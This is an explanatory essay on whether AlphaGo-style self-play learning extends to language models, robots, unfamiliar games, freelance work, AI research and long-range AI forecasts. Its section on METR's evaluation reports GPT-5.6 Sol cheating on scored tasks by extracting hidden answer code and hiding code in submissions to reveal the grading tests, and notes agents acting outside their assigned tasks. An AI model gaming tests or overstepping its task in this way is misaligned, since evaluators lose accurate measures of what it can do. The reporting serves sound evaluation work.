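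AlphaGo Zero's search avoids this problem, but Jang points out that programs can also get better targets without a search. For games like StarCraft, where searching is impractical, researchers can train a specialist to beat one fixed opponent, then train the main program to imitate the specialist in games against that opponent. This gives the main program a target for each move, as search does.

To train its model, DeepSeek tried using a second network to score each step of an answer. It found that steps were hard to define in general reasoning and that the benefits did not justify the extra computation. Inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, it also tried Monte Carlo tree search. The model marked its reasoning steps with tags, and a search guided by a value network looked for answers, which then served as training data. The search could improve answers when the value network was trained in advance,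 but DeepSeek could not get the model to keep improving through its own searches, as AlphaZero had.

Their reasons were that the number of possible continuations grows far faster in text than in chess, and that the search depends at every step on a value network that is hard to train. Jang adds that AlphaZero's formula for choosing moves relies on visiting the same move repeatedly. If you sample the next sentence of an argument 800 times, nearly every sentence will be different and get only one visit, so the counts don't show which is best.

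Patel, the podcast's host, suggested that language models already do something similar when they try an approach and backtrack when it fails. Jang agreed that the models can reason in a humanlike way without an explicit tree, but he still expects some kind of forward search to return. He thinks such search suits mathematics better than a business negotiation.

Other results support that view. In January 2025, the month DeepSeek published R1, a Microsoft team reported on rStar-Math, which used tree search to produce training data for small models. It required each reasoning step to include Python code and discarded steps whose code would not run. Later that year, *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into training on checkable rewards. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for that size, and took 5.7 times fewer chip-hours to train. Both successes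 involved small models and problems with known answers, so they do not show that DeepSeek's attempt would now work at its original scale or on other subjects.

AlphaProof is informative here because its moves are also text. Its search worked despite an enormous choice of moves; it sampled tactics and tried more of them along important paths. The main difference is that Lean rejects invalid steps at once and shows exactly what remains to be proved, while in ordinary prose a plausible but wrong step can go unnoticed for pages. Hassabis also writes that Gemini's Deep Think mode, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, used an approach inspired by AlphaGo, but he does not say which parts it used.

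### Robots trained in simulation

A computer can calculate the result of a Go move or a Lean proof step exactly, but it can only approximate the result of a robot's movement. Engineers can still give robots millions of practice attempts by training them in an approximate simulator, as DeepMind did for the tokamak. They often vary the simulator at random, so that in each run the robot might be heavier, the floor more slippery or the motors slower to respond. A network that copes with thousands of variations is more likely to cope with the real robot, because the real robot is effectively another variation.

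In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts from a moderate scramble and 20% from the hardest. An ordinary algorithm computed which faces to turn, so only the hand movements were learned.

In 2023, a team at the University of Zurich reported that its racing drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The researchers trained it in simulation, then used a small amount of data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a network that controlled the motors directly. In both cases, the course was known beforehand and performance was measured by time. Unlike Go, drone racing has no exact simulator, but it meets most of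 the other conditions that Go satisfies.

Many household and factory tasks are harder to simulate, because cloth folds, cables bend and parts stick. Some teams therefore train on the robot itself. A group led by Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley reported in 2025 that robots took one to two and a half hours to learn tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer's circuit board, and then succeeded nearly every time. During training, people showed the robot how to do each task and took over when it went wrong. A separate network learned to recognise success from camera images, and its output served as the robot's reward.

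In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that learning from practice had more than doubled its robot's speed on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso. People labelled attempts as successes or failures and corrected the robot when necessary. Both projects avoided several obstacles that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had listed in 2019. Demonstrations reduced the number of attempts needed, and human supervisors reduced the risk of damage. But people had to provide demonstrations, supervision and a way to recognise success for each task.

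Robotics also lacks the steady trends that made Jones's results with Hex useful. Jang said in 2026 that computation and performance were clearly related among language models but not among leading robot models. He attributes this partly to the fact that robotics teams are still trying to produce particular abilities and do not yet need to use computation efficiently.

### The case for learning from experience

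Silver and Sutton argue that learning from experience will nevertheless extend to open environments. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and Silver, who led AlphaGo, divide recent AI into an era of simulation, which produced the game programs, and an era of human data, which produced language models. They accept that the game programs never moved beyond closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models handled a much wider range of tasks but, in Silver and Sutton's view, lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

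Silver and Sutton begin their argument for a third era with the limits of human data. Developers have used up most of the high-quality text, or soon will, and existing text does not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. Human judgement also limits what a program can learn. If an expert rates a proposed experiment before anyone performs it, the program cannot learn that an idea the expert dislikes would have worked. Silver and Sutton imagine a program trained on the beliefs of a thousand years ago, which would have reasoned about physics in religious terms and could have corrected its errors only by interacting with the world.

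They therefore propose agents that act for months or years, use sensors and computer tools as well as conversation, and learn from the measured consequences of their actions. Such an agent would also build a world model, a learned simulator like MuZero's. A health assistant, for example, might predict how recommending a gym would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, then use those predictions to plan. But people's lives involve far more hidden information and chance than MuZero's games.

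Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology is already a sufficient foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms. By their account, AlphaProof, one of their main examples, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. This is good evidence that a system's own experience can take it beyond human data when a program can verify the results, but much weaker evidence that the same approach would work for the health assistant.

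Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this approach. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that his London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. Three of the six people named as cofounders in September had worked with him on AlphaStar. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes world models as central to his plan.

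In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, whose firm Sequoia invested in the company, go further. They describe a system with no pre-training that would discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience. AlphaZero is a precedent for learning without human data, but AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 are not, since both began with large amounts of human text. The funding shows only that investors expect the approach to work.

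### Where the rewards would come from

The main objection to extending this approach is that the world does not provide a score. Silver and Sutton answer that it provides plenty of signals, including costs, exam results, crop yields, energy use and people's reports of pain or pleasure. They count human feedback as grounded in the world if it reports a consequence, such as someone saying a cake is good after tasting it. An expert's approval of the recipe doesn't count, because it only predicts how the cake will taste.

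A measure that signals something good is not necessarily a good goal. A low resting heart rate usually indicates fitness, but a drug can lower it without making anyone fitter. A program optimized hard enough to lower heart rate might recommend the drug.

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A user would state a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. If the user became dissatisfied, the system would change how it combined them. The agent would learn from these measurements most of the time, so Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human data would support a large amount of independent learning.

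They report no experiment that tests whether a small amount is enough. A user who gives one rating a week provides 52 a year, whereas AlphaZero learned from millions of game results. A company could collect 52 million a year from a million users, but those users would want different things, and each rating would reflect many events besides the agent's advice. The sensors would supply far more data, but the agent would still need the ratings to determine how to weigh it.

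The proposal also depends on people noticing a bad reward in time to correct it. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody exploits them. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. Relying on correction is workable for a fitness plan, where a user can notice poor advice and ignore it. It is harder when the harm takes years to appear or cannot be undone, or when a user is pleased with advice that is bad for them.

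Slow real-world feedback limits the approach even when the reward is right. Silver and Sutton accept that a new drug still needs trials, which take time. Such delays would slow the learning they propose, though they suggest the delays could also usefully slow AI's improvement of itself.

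## How current systems perform on unfamiliar games and on open-ended work

AlphaZero could only play board games, so nobody could compare its play with its performance at ordinary work. Current language models can attempt almost any task that can be done on a computer. Researchers can therefore test the same models, or closely related ones, on closed tasks with an exact score and on open-ended tasks that people have to judge.

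### Games without stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of AI systems, released it in March 2026 and explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from elsewhere would help as little as possible.

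AlphaZero received the rules and the winning condition of every game it played, and ARC-AGI-3 withholds both. Otherwise the setting resembles Go. The grid changes only when the player acts, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and the software recognises a finished level. MuZero also had to learn what its moves did, but it could play a huge number of practice games first. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action from the first contact with a game. If people need *h* actions for a level (roughly the median among those who finished it) and a program needs *a*, the program's score for that level is

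min(1.15, h/a)²

A program that needs twice as many actions as people to finish a level scores 25% on it. The testers stop a program once it has used five times as many actions as people, so a finished level is worth at least about 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the designers kept only games that at least two of the ten finished. Many games had six or more finishers, but a typical person might not finish every game.

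Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in March 2026 on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models, at 0.50%. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, at the human pace, would have scored 6.7%. The best models were therefore failing most of the introductory levels or wasting many moves on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, released in September 2026, scored 62.7%.

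### One model, two harnesses

Astra scored 62.7% using ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9% on the same games.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Astra reasons privately before it replies. The Standard harness discards this reasoning before the next turn, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses a long session so the model can continue. A Go program would gain little from this memory, because the board shows nearly everything that matters for the next move. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules a player has worked out do not appear on the screen, so a player who forgets them has to discover them again.

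| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected performance. With the Standard harness it had a large effect, although Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept.

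OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one setting that retains the model's reasoning and another that turns on compaction. With both enabled, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain for one generation of models. The 99.9% score, which Astra achieved with the Provider Adapter, is a better guide to what it can do in practice, since nothing in that harness is specific to these games. ARC Prize had good reason to distrust game-specific harnesses, because a hand-built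 one had raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. But Astra was much more expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

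In another test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. Like MuZero, Astra built a simulator of an unfamiliar game and planned with it, but it did so within one session.

This is the best evidence so far that a general system can cope with a game it has not seen. How much of it reflects transfer of skill depends on how much Astra had trained on similar games, which the scores alone cannot show. A developer can generate many similar games, have a model solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model matched numbers to the test's colours in its reasoning, although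 the instructions had never mentioned colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful.

The games also require players to both discover rules and reason visually. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, came with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, meant to show how much of the difficulty is visual. Its designers could not make these versions fully equivalent to the originals because part of the games' logic is spatial.

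ARC Prize does not present Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. It notes that the games, with their fixed, deterministic mechanics and closed goals, do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Mathematics with checkable answers

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems written by mathematicians for the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest group. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. Unlike Go, these problems can't be approached through a short list of possible moves, but like Go, they have a definite answer that a program can check. This check is less strict than checking a proof in Lean, since a model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can choose which problem to work on, because the mathematicians have already chosen.

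### Messier software tasks

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has studied what happens as computer tasks become less tidy. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

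p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in the study, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter.

To measure how tasks differ apart from length, the team checked the longer tasks for 16 features that they expected to make real work harder. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. For example, a task may use up a limited resource or make an irreversible early mistake likely. The surroundings may change on their own or make it hard to tell which effects the agent caused. The scoring criteria may be partly hidden, or the agent may be unable to check its answer before submitting it.

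Go is somewhat messy by these definitions. A match would score about three points because an opponent exploits weak moves and a player cannot take back a move or restart a lost game. The average task in the study scored 3.2. Go lacks the features involving unclear goals and missing information, which account for much of the difference between a game and a research project. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

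After allowing for task length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. The messiest task scored 8, so the study did not test work as messy as writing a research paper. The team also chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably exaggerates the effect and makes it a poorer guide to later models.

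An experiment with a single task, finding a fact in one of many documents, shows how hard it is to predict what will make a task harder for a model. The researchers gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, "AR report", and then guessed. The file was called "ARA report". Without a name to search for, o1 looked more widely.

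### Open-ended AI research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work from the messy end of this scale. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data. An agent, here a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps, had to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission, a method Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation.

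The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credit, graphics processors for experiments, and access to the web. The reviewers gave one paper 2 points out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors noticed that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

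The agents then abandoned those ideas on weak evidence. Each tested its most ambitious hypothesis on a small dataset, got a disappointing result and settled for something less interesting. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but committed to a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that a few failed attempts to find a signal inside the model do not show that none exists.

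A separate AI reviewer, which could see only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although the criticism called for new data or a different method. The reviewer had found many of the faults that the human experts later considered decisive, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally important.

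If AI reviewers can distinguish good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards and train models on research much as they now do on mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both. Human verdicts are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

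Agents do well on closed tasks in AI research, so the subject does not explain the agents' failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a project in which agents beat the human record for training a small language model quickly, a task that a program can score. The agents that failed lacked the judgement to decide whether an experiment was convincing or a result was worth reporting.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Neither model was the strongest available by the autumn of 2026.

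### Freelance projects and a small shop

Freelance work usually comes with a brief, so the worker does not have to define the task. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI test AI systems on such work in the Remote Labor Index. According to Epoch AI, the index contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects and earned over $140,000. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

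The best rate was 2.5%, or six projects, when the index appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, which does not correspond to a whole number of projects out of 240.)

The rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. The newer systems had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft. The testers also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other two $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. As with ARC-AGI-3, the results measure the combined ability of the model and its surrounding software.

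The evaluators also tried to replace themselves with an AI judge. They adjusted it until its acceptance rate for older models' work matched the human rate of 3.3%, then applied it to newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem, and current AI models handle 3D software poorly. The AI judge still ranked the models well, so it could help track progress, but using it as a training reward would have encouraged attractive pictures with bad 3D models behind them.

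Models did about as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, and if anything slightly better on the long ones. A model may finish a long piece of coding in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Time horizons therefore cannot summarise performance on this kind of work as they do on software tasks.

Even these projects are tidier than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with practical usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions.

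Running a business is less self-contained, because customers and suppliers react to what the agent does. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers and set prices, but it gave discounts to customers who argued for them, sold metal cubes below cost and lost money overall. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools and fixed procedures mostly stopped the losses, though people could still talk them into bad deals. This is a single case study, and the customers were partly testing the shop for fun. Still, a customer looking for an undeserved discount acts much like the adversary that looked for KataGo's mistakes.

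### When a model cheats on the test

Even on software tasks with automatic scoring, a model's measured ability can depend on what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR considers it cheating to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score its work.

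| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because few tasks are long enough to measure a model this strong. If Sol's cheating attempts on those tasks are counted as successes instead of failures, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer time. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Kwa and colleagues measured horizons doubling every seven months, and at that rate a 24-fold rise would take about two and a half years.

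METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The rules of Go leave no doubt about who won, even when an adversary beat KataGo on a scoring technicality. In a software task, the scoring program doesn't check everything the task's author intended, so someone has to decide whether a solution does what the author wanted. Test agents in 2026 also acted on computer systems outside their assigned tasks, which a Go program can't do because it can only place stones.

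### A difference in kind or a delay

If models improve as fast at messy tasks as at clean ones, they should reach similar success rates on both, mainly just later on the messy ones. To check whether the rates of improvement differ, Kwa and colleagues split their tasks by messiness. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both the messier and cleaner groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Success remained lower in the messier group throughout, but the team found no sign of slower progress or a plateau.

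These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. A rise of 40 percentage points in 28 months is about 1.4 points a month. If each point of messiness lowers the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, models reach the same success rate nearly six months later on a task one point messier, and about a year and a half later on a task three points messier. The estimate assumes steady progress and applies an average penalty to short tasks, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

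The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 argues that current reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on correctness. If so, progress would stall in fields without such feedback, however good the models became elsewhere. METR's data count against the strongest form of this view, because models improved at equal rates on messier and less messy tasks, and the messier ones included some with hidden scoring criteria or no way to check an answer. But most of METR's tasks still had automatic scoring, and none was as messy as a research project.

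The freelance results also suggest a delay, because the best success rate rose sixfold in less than a year even with human evaluators judging the work. But the best system still failed on more than four out of five projects, and the rise started from a low rate and could slow once models have completed the easiest projects. The evidence on open-ended research is a handful of runs from one summer, which cannot show a trend. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

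## Predictions drawn from AlphaGo and how they turned out

People began using Go to forecast progress in other fields as soon as AlphaGo won, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. A forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to Go, so the reasoning behind it matters as much as whether it came true.

### Forecasts about Go itself

In spring 2014, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom when a program would beat a top Go professional in an even game. Coulom had named Monte Carlo tree search, and his program Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional, Norimoto Yoda, after starting with four extra stones. He guessed ten years and added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

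Many others had made the same guess. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called the leap completely unexpected. Go programmers could measure how fast their programs were improving, but they could not predict from that trend when somebody would find a much better way to judge positions.

Experts have both underestimated and overestimated progress in games. Coulom's forecast was too pessimistic by about eight years, but Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, were far too optimistic. In 1958, they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

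### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

The most explicit attempt to draw a general lesson from Go grew out of an older disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued mainly on a blog in late 2008 and debated live in June 2011. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI system improving itself, within weeks or hours, until it is far smarter than anything around it. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with many firms building specialised parts and sharing them.

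In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero fit his view of AI progress much better than Hanson's. As he understood Hanson, the knowledge people have built up in each field should prevent sudden gains across many fields at once. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson's view also implied that no laboratory would get far ahead alone, because it would need components from many other companies, yet AlphaGo Zero had very few components. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all professionals in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

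Yudkowsky knew that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but he noted that people had still needed centuries to learn the game. Hanson's supporters could reply that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast learner would be slow to absorb. Yudkowsky asked them to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it. He also admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

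Yudkowsky's account gives too little weight to hardware. He mentions that AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's chips, but it used those to play a match, not to train. In training, according to Silver and colleagues, each move took about 0.4 seconds. At 200 moves per game, 4.9 million games played one after another would take about 4,500 days. To finish in three days, the team must have run about 1,500 games at a time. The design was simple, but few organisations could have afforded to use it this way. He did allow that Google's chips might be one reason nobody else could build such a program.

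Whether AlphaGo Zero learned quickly also depends on whether it is compared with one human player or with all of them. One of Yudkowsky's readers guessed that a serious player plays two games a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 games, and that 120 million people have played in history. That makes about 5 trillion games, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played, though AlphaGo Zero played over a hundred times as many as any one of those people. Other readers objected that people also learn by solving problems and discussing games, so the number of games is a poor measure of human learning.

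### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that the debate was about tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was another, and he had never claimed that there would be no more. He argued that people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. He preferred to judge how complicated a broadly capable system must be by looking at one that exists, such as the human brain.

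This reply is logically sound, but it may understate the evidence. One reader pointed out that AlphaGo Zero replaced a complicated combination of parts with a simpler one and played better, which is more than adding a tool.

Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a program like AlphaGo Zero had a 90% chance of appearing if general AI turns out to be simple, and a 60% chance if it turns out to be complicated. Someone who started with even odds should, after seeing such a program, give simplicity a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Hanson in effect argued that the two chances are nearly equal, because simple tools for narrow tasks turn up either way.

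Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

### How general systems arrived

Language models soon began to provide such a record. In a comment from about 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that much of what Yudkowsky had said about AlphaGo Zero also fit GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3. Both models used a simple, standard design and a lot of computation, and beat many specialised programs without further training on the task. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead. A year later, he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else's systems, which is a long lead for a software product but far short of a foom.

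The comparison fails on human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding it, while GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words that people had written. Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge would matter, but he misjudged how a machine would acquire it. In 2008 he thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand as logical statements. Yudkowsky dismissed most of Cyc as bogus, and language models have since far surpassed it. Within months of training, they also absorbed much of what people have written, which counts against the assumption Yudkowsky had asked Hanson's supporters to write down.

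Neither man had used Go to predict that AI would be pre-trained on human text. A reader of Yudkowsky's post came closer in 2017 by considering how Go differs from the world. The reader argued that a general AI, unlike a Go program, would have to learn most of what it knows from human testimony, just as someone who has never been to China knows about it only from other people. The reader didn't say how or when this would happen.

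Learning from a system's own attempts returned later, when OpenAI and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models that had already learned from text. This sequence resembles the original AlphaGo, which imitated people before practising against itself, more than AlphaGo Zero. The later models are also less clear evidence for simplicity, because developers added tools, other software and several stages of training.

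*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the whole debate, found fairly clear evidence on five topics. It sided with Yudkowsky on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before simulations of scanned human brains. Hanson had thought the simulations were slightly more likely to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also considers that outcome less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster.

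The review sided with Hanson on whether AI systems could share what they had learned, whether improvements to one system would help others, and how much computing power would matter. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. But the computation used for machine-learning runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. Some readers disputed the verdict on sharing because developers still train most large models from scratch.

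By autumn 2026, no system had made the jump Yudkowsky described. His forecast concerns what happens once an AI system can do most AI research itself, so the question remains open.

### From Go to chess

The most successful prediction from AlphaGo Zero, and one of the narrowest, came from a reader in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, who expected the method to work for chess with almost no changes. Another reader doubted it and suspected that a chess program would do best with no neural network at all. He argued that in chess, counting the pieces is a good guide to who is ahead, and almost any legal move may turn out to be best, so a fast search with a quick evaluation should beat a slow neural network.

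AlphaZero beat Stockfish less than two months later. The doubter replied that AlphaZero's chips had roughly 5,000 times as much processing power. If each doubling of speed was worth 20 Elo points, that much hardware would have added about 240 points to Stockfish's rating, enough to score about 80% against the unimproved version. AlphaZero had scored 64% in the first published match. His objection was reasonable, but in 2020 Stockfish's developers made the program considerably stronger by adding a small neural network. The prediction came true because chess and Go share features such as exact rules and a clear result.

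### The sceptics and Dota 2

In February 2018, Quanta Magazine reported that researchers were struggling to apply systems like AlphaZero "beyond the arcade". In *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018), Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that Go has every property that makes a task easy to learn, and that only its enormous number of possible moves makes it hard. He concluded that people could safely dismiss predictions of imminent human-level AI that rested on AlphaGo alone. He wrote that even the video game Dota 2, which shares most of these properties, was "far beyond our grasp right now".

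About a year later, OpenAI Five beat the world champions. Kurenkov's remark described the state of the field in 2018 and gave no date, so it was not strictly a forecast, but few readers would have expected an AI to win so soon. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* uses the win as an example of a result that is hard to classify, because the match allowed so few of the game's characters.

Kurenkov changed his assessment before that match. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw*, also from 2018, includes his response to an earlier version's win against a human team in five-on-five Dota 2. He called the win far more impressive than the results in Go and noted that it had required no major new algorithm. OpenAI had used an established method with 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores. But he argued that Dota 2 was still simple compared with the real world because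 it is easy to simulate and requires no perception or motor control.

This may look like moving the goalposts, but Kurenkov had already included cheap simulation in his original list. His mistake was to treat the properties that Dota 2 lacks as barriers without asking whether the remaining ones could compensate. In Dota 2, simulated practice made up for hidden information and long games. (*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites the Dota 2 program as one that needed human data to get started, but The Gradient correctly describes it as learning through self-play.)

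His broader argument has held up better. In The Gradient, he objected to having AI systems learn from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. People who take up a board game ask about the rules and remember similar games, and he thought most AI systems should also start with prior experience or instructions. Language models start with both, though he did not predict that text would provide so much of the experience.

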